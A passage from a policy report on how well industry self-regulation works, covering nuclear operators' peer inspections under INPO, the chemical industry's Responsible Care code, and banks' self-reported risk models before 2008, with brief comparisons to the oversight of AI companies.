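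API and other industry groups created the Center for Offshore Safety, although API's involvement went against the commission's clearest advice. In 2016 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine were still calling on the industry to establish an independent safety organization with no advocacy role (*Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization*, Oil & Gas Journal, 2016). The Center may have done useful work, but five years after the commission's report the industry still had no equivalent of INPO, so a shared fate and plenty of money were evidently not enough to create one.

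### Fewer federal inspections in 2026

The NRC is now reducing the inspections that have long accompanied INPO's. Its commissioners voted on 25 March 2026 for changes that, together with others already made or proposed, cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Nuclear News reported in *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) that the total at a typical site would fall from about 2,000 hours a year to 1,245. The plan keeps at least two resident inspectors at every existing plant. By 2028, the NRC will also stop leading the mock attacks that test plants' security and will instead observe as plants lead them, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

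The NRC's formal reliance on INPO has not grown. It covers only training and dates back decades. INPO runs the accreditation of utilities' training programs, and the NRC checks once a year that the process satisfies the agency's training rule. A five-member panel makes each accreditation decision, and three of its members come from outside the nuclear utilities. Place told Gallier that INPO's relationship with the NRC had not changed after President Trump's May 2025 executive orders on nuclear power, including an order for the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens on plants.

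INPO's work has become part of the argument for inspecting less. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said at the March conference that the industry's high performance, and INPO's role in it, gave Nieh confidence in the changes to the agency's programs. Nieh also told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". According to an official NRC biography, Nieh worked at INPO on loan from the utility Southern Nuclear before joining the Commission, so the chairman is well informed about INPO but not entirely detached from it.

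King's paper makes a reasonable case for some cuts. Inspection hours had fallen by only 7% since 2000, while plants' performance had improved far more, and some inspection procedures rarely found anything. For 2025 the NRC put 90 of the country's 95 reactors in its top performance category, according to *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* in Nuclear Engineering International. But the plants achieved that with about 2,000 hours of inspection a year, which doesn't show how they will perform with 1,245. If standards slip, INPO may notice first, but its grades are secret and it needs the backing of a strong NRC when a company resists.

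INPO also has to persuade a new kind of company to join. Of the nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot program for new reactors in April 2026, Camacho found only one, Natura Resources, in INPO's program for reactor suppliers. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Many of these start-ups have secret designs and investors to satisfy, and INPO has had to negotiate nondisclosure agreements before talking to some of them. In July TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO itself (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). Companies that stay out can free-ride on the reputation INPO's members have built, and an accident at one of them could still hurt the whole industry.

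### The conditions behind INPO's success

INPO's founders hardly competed with each other. Most utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, and state regulators usually let them recover their costs from customers. A utility could share its best ideas without losing business, and spend more on safety without falling behind. INPO survived the move to competitive markets, which suggests that it can cope with some rivalry. But a nuclear plant costs so little to run once built that its owner can normally sell all the power it produces, so helping another plant run better still takes few customers away. Oil companies lacked this advantage, because knowing how to drill a difficult well could win them business.

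The industry was also small and uniform enough for comparisons between plants to be useful. The 26 chief executives could meet in one room, and their plants were similar enough that they could all see what a poor grade implied. Inspectors from another utility had relevant experience and were not there to learn trade secrets. INPO could pay them properly, and it had no lobbying arm whose work might suffer if it set demanding standards.

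Above all, a company that ignored its peers could lose money long before it had an accident, because its insurance might cost more or the NRC might close its plant. Hausman similarly argues that the companies that bought reactors from utilities had a strong financial reason to be careful only because a strict regulator could shut an unsafe plant, and that the result might not hold if regulation weakened.

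The same electric power industry took much less care where this pressure was missing. The Deepwater Horizon commission recounts that utilities that opposed regulation of coal ash, the toxic waste from coal-fired power stations, relied on their own voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In December 2008 a dam in eastern Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash. Its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear plants and belonged to INPO, but its coal ash operations had no INPO team visiting every two years and no federal regulator ready to close them. The comparison isn't perfect, because coal ash frightens people less than radiation does and a spill at one utility threatened the others less.

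## Does a voluntary code change conduct without penalties? The chemical industry's Responsible Care

Responsible Care is a voluntary code in which chemical companies promise to reduce pollution, prevent accidents and be open with the people who live near their plants. For more than a decade, the US trade association that ran it let members grade themselves and expelled no one for failing to meet the code. Responsible Care relied mostly on persuasion, whereas a federal regulator and an insurer gave INPO's grades some force. None of the main studies found that Responsible Care reduced pollution. It may have reduced accidents, and it seems to have protected chemical companies' share prices.

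### What members promised

Canada's chemical industry introduced Responsible Care in the mid-1980s, hoping to change companies' culture as well as their procedures. By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted a version of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. Process Engineering's *Responsible Care racks up ten years of action* (2000) reports that Britain's chemical trade association adopted the code in 1989 and later made it compulsory for members.

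The American chemical industry had a poor reputation, and the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal made it much worse. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks unsafe. The US association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified it the following year. Companies had to sign up to remain members.

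*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox, describes how the early program worked. Its six codes together listed more than 100 management practices, covering emergency planning with local communities, pollution prevention, process safety, workers' health, distribution, and the safe use of products. The codes specified what companies should organize but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

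Each company graded its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association did not publish individual results. Companies could "move at the pace that's right for them", in the association's words, as long as they reported some progress. The association could in theory revoke a company's membership, but a board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was partly responsible for this leniency, since it restricts the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on one another. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, adds that a company facing a penalty under a voluntary program can leave.

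In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an advocacy organization, tested members' openness by telephoning 192 plants with nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced a voluntary review of members' procedures by people from other companies. The review wasn't an audit and didn't identify violations of the law. When the Research Group repeated its test in 1998, only 25% of plants were willing and able to give the information, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014).

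### Whether members cut their pollution

Besides King and Lenox, two economists studied the program as it operated before it required outside certification. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) examines plants' toxic releases. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examines accidents at a similar set of plants.

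| Study | Plants and years | Comparison | Main estimate for members |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants of about 1,500 companies, 1987–1996 | Yearly improvement of members and other chemical companies | Slower improvement, but not significant when each company is compared with itself over time |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants of 1,759 companies, 1988–2001 | Members' plants and statistically similar plants of non-members | 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution |
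| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants of 1,867 companies, 1988–2001 | Members' plants and statistically similar plants of non-members | 2.99 fewer serious accidents per 100 plants a year, or 0.66 fewer by a second method |

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, in which manufacturers report their releases of listed chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated the emissions *E*\* to expect from a plant with *s* employees:

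*E*\* = α + β₁*s* + β₂*s*²

King and Lenox estimated the three coefficients separately for each narrow branch of the industry and each year. A plant that emitted more than *E*\* was dirty for its size and type. King and Lenox averaged the plants' scores for each company and checked whether the company's score improved from year to year.

Members improved slightly more slowly than non-members. The difference was 0.045 on a scale where companies' yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time, which removes any permanent differences between companies. This comparison could use only data from companies that joined or left Responsible Care during the study. The estimated difference grew to 0.070, but it was much less certain and no longer statistically significant. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the code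 brought no benefit than that it did harm.

The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about two. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If that attention led non-members to improve, comparing them with members would understate the code's effect. But tighter regulation or cheaper technology could also explain why non-members improved.

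### Whether the code attracted dirty companies

In 1990 members polluted more than non-members of similar size in the same branch of the industry, and they were concentrated in dirtier branches. They were also larger and better known. Lenox interprets this pattern as adverse selection, in which dirty companies joined for the code's good name. Membership could also help a company in court, because following a common industry standard is evidence that it was not negligent. Lenox draws on this work and a later study with Jennifer Nash to argue that codes without explicit penalties are likely to attract dirty companies.

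The 1990 figures are weaker evidence than they seem that the code attracted heavy polluters, because most of those members had probably joined the association before it had a code. The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 provide a better test. They were also dirtier than the companies that stayed out, although the relationship between pollution and membership was weaker. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving to protect their reputations. The code clearly failed to screen out heavy polluters, but it's less clear that it attracted them.

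### How the later pollution study handles the choice to join

Because companies chose whether to join, members may have differed from other companies in ways that affected their pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this with instrumental variables, factors that make a company more likely to join but have no other effect on pollution at the plant in question. For companies with several plants, they used the characteristics of the other plants. An earlier draft of their paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make the company more willing to join, but it wouldn't directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

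For the full sample, which included companies with only one plant, they instead used whether the company had belonged to the association before the code existed and how common membership was in its part of the industry. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of that decline.

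The assumption behind the method would fail if Dow applied lessons from New Jersey in Louisiana. But such lessons would normally reduce pollution in Louisiana and make membership look better than it was, so they can't easily explain an unfavorable result. Past membership in the association is a more doubtful instrument, because companies that had joined a lobby group years earlier may have had lasting habits that affected their pollution directly.

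The result also depends heavily on the statistical adjustments. In the draft, pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants during the 1990s, against 2.6% at other plants. This comparison probably makes the members look better than it should, because dirty plants can often make large, cheap cuts that cleaner plants have already made. Still, the gap is a reason to be cautious about the exact figure of 15.9%. It is safer to conclude that two groups of researchers, using different methods, looked for a reduction in pollution due to the code and neither found one.

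### The better result for accidents

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted accidents that killed at least one worker or put at least three in the hospital. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, report only 304 in 23,780 plant-years. The rate was higher at members' plants, with 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year against 1.12 at other plants. The favorable result therefore depends on an estimate of how many accidents members would have had without the code.

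To estimate this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of a company's toxic releases that federal law classed as hazardous air pollutants. A company that already had to cut these pollutants would find it cheaper to join a program that also called for pollution cuts. The equipment for cutting them, such as an incinerator for waste gases, does little to prevent a fall or an explosion, so the share should affect whether a company joined without directly affecting its accidents. They estimated that the code prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants owned by members, a reduction of 69%.

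That estimate seems too large, because it implies that without the code members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants. For the accidents most closely related to the code, the model predicts 6.70 per 100 plants without it, which is impossible because those accidents are included in the 4.31 total. The main estimate was also significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply, and the estimate for fatal accidents was not significant.

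The second method matched members' plants with similar plants outside the program and gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. That would still be a fall of almost 30%, and it is easier to believe, though matching can't correct for unmeasured differences. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran calculate that even this smaller effect saved $180 million a year, but they assume that each accident caused $26 million of property damage, which seems high for a category that includes workers' falls.

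A code could reduce accidents without reducing pollution because improving safety is often cheaper and more profitable for a company than cutting pollution. An accident can lead to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and workers want to prevent it too. Managers can sometimes improve safety just by paying more attention to it. Under Responsible Care, chief executives had to sign an annual report and discuss their records with their counterparts at regional meetings. Cutting toxic releases may require a company to redesign its production process or buy expensive equipment. The company might gain little in return, since some of the chemicals in the inventory were legal to release.

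The safety benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues used a similar method on data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the code helped mainly in its early years or that other companies caught up. The early effect may instead have been small or absent, given the problems with the original estimate.

### What people inside the program described

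Researchers who talked to participants thought better of the code than the pollution figures would suggest. Joseph Rees, who had earlier studied INPO, saw something similar developing among chemical companies. The association held thousands of meetings at which experienced companies could advise the less experienced and put pressure on the laggards. Chemical companies also buy a lot from one another, so a large customer could insist that its suppliers follow the code. Barnett and King note in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that, apart from a few anecdotes, no one had observed companies punishing each other this way.

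Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, called the program far-reaching and sophisticated but found that it suffered from collective action problems such as free-riding. A first-person account in *Environmental Ethics* concludes that corporate self-regulation can do some good but the public still needs government regulation. It cites the association's abolition of its Public Advisory Panel in 2000 as a sign of weak commitment.

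The interviews and the statistics may both be right. King and Lenox mention a study of 16 plants by Nash and Jennifer Howard, who found that the code had the most influence on companies that already had an environmental program. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft likewise finds that the code lowered pollution at a small group of plants but raised it at a much larger group. A visitor to one of the better plants could have seen a real improvement. People who run a program also have reasons to give it credit, so interviews are better evidence of how a code can work than of how often it works.

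### Outside certification from 2005

In 2002 the association defended itself against Lenox's findings by saying that it had replaced the program's old codes with a modern management system and added a security program with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). It also decided to require independent certification of every member. Accredited auditors began certifying members under the new rules in 2005. All members had to complete their first certification by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years.

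Critics had some influence on these reforms. Barnett and King say the program's leadership changed partly because of articles suggesting that members had not cut their pollution, and that the association reportedly disciplined some members afterwards. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports King's view that effective programs need an outside threat, from government or advocacy groups, and a clear and impartial check on compliance. Certification brought Responsible Care closer to having such a check.

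Two later studies tested whether it worked. Both used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change at members' plants with the change at other plants over the same years:

effect = (members after − members before) − (others after − others before)

Two studies of Responsible Care used a method that removes influences affecting all the plants equally, such as a recession. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. Neither study's results changed when it accounted for companies choosing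 whether to belong.

This is partly because the auditors checked only that a company had a system for setting goals, measuring progress and correcting problems. They didn't require any particular level of emissions, so a heavy polluter with good paperwork could pass. The external auditors in the White House accord will similarly assess AI companies' controls, so the value of their audits will depend on how closely good controls are related to safe models.

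Certification also had less to add by the time it was introduced. A draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that US law covered 13% of the program's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. Non-members had to obey the same laws, so an evaluation could detect only the benefit of doing more than the law required. Certification might have achieved more in 1990, when the code covered many things that the law did not.

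### How the code protected share prices

Barnett and King examined a different possible benefit. When one chemical company has an accident, investors may expect tighter regulation or lower demand for the whole industry and sell its competitors' shares too. Barnett and King searched news reports from 1980 to 2000 and found 92 suitable accidents that had injured or killed someone, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. They measured how these accidents affected the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations.

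For each company, they used the previous months' trading to estimate how its shares normally moved with the market. The abnormal return on a given day is the part of the actual return *R* that the market's return *R*ₘ doesn't explain:

abnormal return = *R* − (*a* + *bR*ₘ)

Here *a* and *b* describe the share's usual behavior. Barnett and King added up the abnormal returns over the five days after each accident. Before Bhopal, the average accident cost other companies in the same branch of the industry about 0.3% of their share value. Between Bhopal and the start of the code, the loss was about 1.1%, or $110 million for a company worth $10 billion. After the code began, the loss was negligible.

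Barnett and King tested whether the improvement came from investors forgetting about Bhopal rather than from the code, and found that the time since the disaster explained little. They also traced the improvement to accidents at the plants of the association's members. Before the code, these accidents hurt other companies more than accidents elsewhere did, and this extra harm disappeared once the code was in force.

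Barnett and King think openness was the reason, although they did not measure it. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising and improved its emergency response center. After touring an Exxon plant and learning how much testing and monitoring went on there, one city manager admitted to no longer having the same fears. People who already understand a plant's risks may be less alarmed when something goes wrong, even if the plant pollutes as much as before.

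The share-price benefit explains why the industry would want a code even if conduct did not improve. It doesn't fully explain why any one company would join, because Barnett and King found that members' shares were no better protected than non-members'. A company's membership helped protect its competitors' shares when it had an accident, but it could get the same protection from their accidents without joining. Lenox argues that a few large companies have so much to lose from the industry's bad reputation that they'll support a program even if others free-ride. Smaller members may want the legal protection, or may join because a large customer expects it.

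A code that protects share prices can also weaken the kind of pressure that led nuclear utilities to inspect one another. If the code reduces the industry's shared losses by reassuring the public, companies have less reason to care how their competitors behave. Evidence is mixed on whether plants became safer, which would justify investors worrying less, but Barnett and King's results don't depend on whether they did.

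### When a code without penalties can work

Responsible Care worked best where following it benefited the companies themselves. A manager who learned at a meeting how to prevent a fire had good reason to use the advice, even if no one checked. Companies had less reason to cut toxic releases, because they paid for the cuts while most of the benefit went to other people. The code called for fire prevention and cuts in toxic releases, but neither was enforced, so companies could follow only the parts that suited them.

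Trade associations have difficulty penalizing members because they depend on members' fees and lobby on their behalf. Expelling the worst polluter would also leave that company with even less pressure to improve. King and Lenox conclude that codes may need penalties from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or an independent certifier. Certification after 2005 brought in outsiders, but they mainly examined companies' management systems. An auditor who measured emissions against a fixed target, with a regulator ready to act on the result, would have been a much stronger check.

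Outsiders also need data that companies can't easily withhold. Researchers could test Responsible Care only because federal law made chemical plants report their toxic releases and serious accidents, whether or not they belonged to the program. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. The association's own records would have shown steady progress, since members graded themselves and had to report some progress every year.

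## Do firms measure their own risk truthfully? Banks before 2008

Chemical companies in Responsible Care graded themselves, but a better grade didn't directly save them money. A large bank can save money by reporting less risk, because regulators use its own risk estimates to decide how much capital it must hold. Researchers have found that banks underreported their risk, especially when they were short of capital. It is less clear that this caused much of the 2008 financial crisis, because most American commercial banks were not yet using their own models to set the capital behind their loans. Five investment banks had switched to Basel II methods, though, under a voluntary program that the SEC ran with very few people.

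Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mostly shareholders' money, that can absorb losses. A bank that funds €100 million of loans with €8 million of capital and €92 million of borrowed money can lose €8 million before its lenders lose anything. Banks usually want to hold less capital, because the same profit spread over a smaller amount gives shareholders a higher return.

### How banks' models came to set their capital

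The international rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators that had 13 member countries in 2008. Each country implements them itself. The Committee's first accord, in 1988, set minimum capital at 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. Nearly every loan to a company had a weight of 100%, so a €100 million loan required €8 million of capital whether the borrower was thriving or close to failure.

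In January 1996 the Committee let banks use internal models for the securities and other assets that they traded. These models estimate value at risk (VaR), the loss that a bank should exceed with only a small, stated probability over a given period. The 1996 rules set the probability at 1% and the period at ten trading days. A bank's requirement was generally a multiple of its average VaR over the previous 60 days:

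capital = (3 + *k*) × average VaR

The add-on *k* depended on how often the bank's daily losses had exceeded its one-day VaR in the past 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce two or three of these breaches a year. Four or fewer breaches left *k* at zero, and ten or more raised it to one.

This was a weak penalty for understating risk. Suppose a bank's true average VaR is $100 million, so honest reporting would require $300 million of capital. If it reports $70 million, it needs only $210 million until the breaches accumulate. Even with the maximum add-on, it needs only 4 × $70 million = $280 million, still less than an honest bank would hold. The supervisor could then demand a better model, which was probably a greater deterrent than the add-on.

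Basel II, which the Committee issued in June 2004, extended the idea to ordinary loans. Under its internal ratings-based approach, a bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default and puts the estimate into the Committee's formula. Banks using the advanced version also estimate how much they would lose in a default. A bank needs its supervisor's explicit approval to use its own ratings, according to the Committee's *The First Pillar*. The Committee wanted riskier loans to require more capital, which the flat 8% had failed to achieve.

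### What a lower estimate is worth

The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains the formula. For a loan to a company with annual sales of at least €50 million, it can be written as:

*K* = [LGD × N( (G(PD) + √*R* × G(0.999)) / √(1 − *R*) ) − PD × LGD] × (1 + (*M* − 2.5)*b*) / (1 − 1.5*b*)

- *K* is the required capital as a share of the amount the borrower would owe at default.
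- PD is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year, in average conditions.
- LGD, the loss given default, is the share of the debt that the bank would fail to recover if the default came during a downturn.
- N is the cumulative standard normal distribution, which turns a threshold into a probability. G is its inverse and turns a probability into a threshold.
- *R* measures how closely the borrower's fortunes follow the general economy. It equals 0.12*w* + 0.24(1 − *w*), where *w* = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50)).
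- *M* is the loan's effective maturity in years.
- *b* controls the adjustment for maturity and equals (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)², where ln is the natural logarithm.

The N term is the borrower's probability of default in a year so bad for the economy that only one year in a thousand should be worse. Multiplying it by LGD gives the expected loss in such a year. The formula then subtracts PD × LGD, the expected loss in an average year, because banks should cover that from income and reserves. The last factor raises the requirement for longer loans, because the borrowers' creditworthiness has more time to deteriorate.

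The table shows the formula applied to a €100 million loan with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years, first with a PD of 1% and then of 0.5%.

| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation *R* | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Default probability in a very bad year | 14.03% | 9.77% |
| Loss in that year (× 45%) | 6.31% | 4.40% |
| After subtracting the average loss | 5.86% | 4.17% |
| Maturity factor | 1.260 | 1.334 |
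| Required capital *K* | 7.39% | 5.57% |
| Capital for the €100 million loan | €7.39 million | €5.57 million |
| Risk weight (12.5 × *K*) | 92.3% | 69.6% |

The lower estimate reduces the required capital by €1.82 million, or about a quarter. The results agree with the illustrative risk weights of 92.32% and 69.61% that the Basel Committee published for these two cases with Basel II. Neither risk weight includes a scaling factor, then estimated at 1.06, that the Committee expected to apply to all such loans. Including it would increase the reduction to €1.93 million.

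Halving the estimated PD doesn't halve the required capital, partly because the formula assumes that safer borrowers depend more on the general economy. But halving the estimate still lets a bank with €7.39 million of capital make about €133 million of these loans instead of €100 million.

A supervisor would find it hard to prove that the lower estimate was wrong. Among 200 similar borrowers, a PD of 1% implies two defaults in an average year and a PD of 0.5% implies one. If borrowers defaulted independently, a bank whose 0.5% estimate was correct would still see two or more defaults in about one year in four. The supervisor would need many years of data, or data from many banks, to distinguish an optimistic model from bad luck.

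### Evidence that banks understated their risk

Researchers with access to data from many banks have made these comparisons. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2014) used German loan records from the years when banks there were changing over to Basel II. Banks moved their loans to the new approach in stages, so some loans had model-based capital requirements while others still had standard ones. The paper found that the default estimates banks used for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. If the true probability in the worked example was 1%, the error there is at the lower end of that range.

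Loans that banks made under the model-based approach had higher default and loss rates than loans with standard requirements, yet significantly lower risk weights. Germany's severe recession soon after Basel II arrived could have pushed defaults above the banks' estimates, which are meant to be long-run averages, but it affected both groups of loans and so does not easily explain the difference between them. *The limits of model-based regulation* also reports that banks charged higher interest on the model-based loans. The people who priced these loans seem to have recognized risks that did not appear in the figures for the regulator.

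In a 2021 version of the study, Behn and colleagues also found more underreporting at banks that had more to gain from it, which suggests a motive. They found that large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones. A small bank that can't afford to build models has to hold the standard amount of capital and compete with banks that hold less.

In a syndicated loan, several banks lend to one borrower together and each estimates the risk separately, so researchers can compare their estimates. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital tended to report lower risk than other members of the same syndicate. The result held when they compared each bank with itself over time, so consistently optimistic models at some banks can't fully explain it.

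Plosser and Santos reported differences between banks' portfolios of up to one percentage point of default probability. In the Committee's table, a fall in that probability from 1.5% to 0.5% lowers the risk weight from 105.59% to 69.61%, which cuts the required capital by about a third. In the 2018 version, Plosser and Santos added that the relationship was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate is presumably easier to defend. The estimates of banks with little capital also explained loan prices less well, so they seem to have contained less information.

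American banks only began using these estimates to set their official capital requirements for loans in 2014, so much of the data probably comes from trial reporting. The bias might be larger once the estimates determined how much capital banks had to hold, or smaller if supervisors then examined the models more closely.

*Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) compares estimates by nine large US banks for syndicated loans that more than one of them had assessed. The banks often disagreed widely about the probability of default, but only a few were consistently high or low, so most of the disagreement may have been honest error. The two studies are compatible, because a bank that shades its estimates only when it is short of capital would not stand out as consistently low. But honest inconsistency is also a problem for a regulator, since two banks with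 the same loans can have very different capital requirements.

The evidence on trading risk is in some ways easier to interpret, because it is clear whether a bank's losses exceeded its reported VaR. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that banks had substantially more of these breaches in the quarter after their equity capital fell. The study's first draft reported three times as many breaches after a one-standard-deviation fall in equity.

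A bank's equity often falls in a crisis, when markets also become more volatile than the past data in its model would suggest, so even honest banks would have extra breaches then. Begley and colleagues dealt with this by using a discontinuity in the Basel rules, where the expected benefit of underreporting suddenly changes although market conditions do not. The results there supported the view that banks underreported risk at least partly to save capital.

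Underreporting was most common when the whole financial system was under stress. The World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015), a summary of the research, concludes that banks' reports were least informative when accuracy mattered most. The timing also means that many banks are likely to be short of capital at once, so a regulator can't assume one bank's error will cancel out another's.

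A bank can understate its risk without falsifying a number. It can choose how many years of data to use or how to simulate future prices, and several choices may be defensible. If managers always prefer the one that saves capital, the risk estimate will be too low. AI developers have similar freedom in choosing how to test a model for dangerous abilities. With banks, at least, outsiders can later compare the estimates with thousands of defaults and daily trading results.

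### The SEC's voluntary program

In 2004 the SEC created the Consolidated Supervised Entities program for large investment banks. The SEC already regulated the banks' broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that trade securities, but had no general authority over the parent companies. A parent that joined accepted supervision of the whole group, and in return its broker-dealer could calculate its capital with mathematical models instead of the SEC's standard rule. The program also helped the firms in the EU, which was about to restrict foreign groups without an equivalent supervisor at home.

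Seven companies joined. The Federal Reserve already supervised two of them, Citigroup and JP Morgan, so the SEC took responsibility for Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. Each had to keep capital of at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets under the Basel standards and hold enough cash or easily sold assets to survive for a year without unsecured loans.

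Bear Stearns ran out of funding in March 2008, and JP Morgan bought it with support from the Federal Reserve. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) found that, by its own figures, the bank had met the program's capital requirement throughout, including the week it collapsed. It had also met its requirement to hold $5 billion in liquid assets, with up to $21 billion in early March. The auditors did not recalculate any of these amounts.

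The liquidity requirement assumed that a bank could always borrow against good collateral, but in March 2008 lenders refused to lend to Bear Stearns even on those terms. SEC chairman Christopher Cox blamed a loss of confidence in a well-capitalized bank. Lee Pickard, who had once run the SEC division responsible for brokers, blamed inadequate capital and too few limits on debt. The auditors thought it "entirely possible" that both were involved, because lenders might have stayed if the bank had had more capital. This seems more plausible than Cox's account, because Bear Stearns was already paying a high price for unsecured loans, so lenders already doubted that it had plenty of capital.

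The auditors also described how Bear Stearns measured its risk. The bank was buying more and more mortgage securities, at times beyond its internal limits, but in 2006 its risk managers mainly had expertise in exotic derivatives. A review of its mortgage models that should have been finished before February 2007 was still incomplete when the bank collapsed. Staff who validated the models sat at the same desk as the traders. The traders hedged with their own models, and the bank used VaR more to report to regulators than to manage risk.

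That last finding should worry any regulator that relies on a company's model. If the people making decisions don't use the model, they have little reason to notice or correct its mistakes. Albert Kyle, the finance professor who advised the auditors, found that this lack of use would also have made it harder for the SEC to understand the bank's risks.

SEC staff knew about Bear Stearns's mortgage holdings, high debt and shortcomings in risk management, but they did not make the bank change. In 2005 they had reviewed a list of proposed stress scenarios for mortgages, but Kyle found no evidence that the bank ran them before 2007. Kyle also found no discussion of the most serious scenario, in which house prices fell, borrowers defaulted and no one would buy mortgage securities.

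The program had only about 13 people monitoring the firms, in teams of three per firm, and another seven inspecting them. The SEC approved four of the five firms before it had finished inspecting them. It also let the firms' internal auditors review risk controls that its own rule required external auditors to review. The inspector general avoided saying that any of this caused the collapse, a question outside the audit's scope. SEC officials accepted 21 of the audit's 26 recommendations.

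When the audit appeared on 25 September 2008, the program had almost no firms left to supervise. Lehman Brothers had announced its bankruptcy ten days earlier, and Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. Cox ended the program on 26 September. "Voluntary regulation does not work," he said in the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), adding that the firms' freedom to leave had weakened the program's mandate.

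Cox had a point, but firms that left would have lost the favorable capital treatment and possibly faced restrictions in Europe. The auditors found no sign that the SEC had pressed Bear Stearns to raise more capital before March 2008, so the bank never had to decide whether to leave. The SEC's failure to use its influence explains what happened at least as well as the lack of a legal mandate does.

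### Whether the rules caused the crisis

American commercial banks entered the crisis with capital requirements for loans that still followed the 1988 Basel accord. This doesn't fit well with the common account that blames Basel II for letting banks run down their capital beforehand. In February 2007, when mortgage losses were already appearing, the Government Accountability Office still called the Basel II framework "proposed" in the United States. American regulators adopted a final rule that December.

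European banks adopted Basel II earlier, but the transition rules limited how far they could reduce their capital. The Committee's timetable set a floor at 95% of the old requirement for 2007, 90% for 2008 and 80% for 2009. A bank whose loans all looked like the example with a PD of 0.5% would have wanted to hold 70% of the old amount, but the floor would have prevented it. The German study is therefore better evidence of how banks behave under Basel II than of how they got into trouble before 2008.

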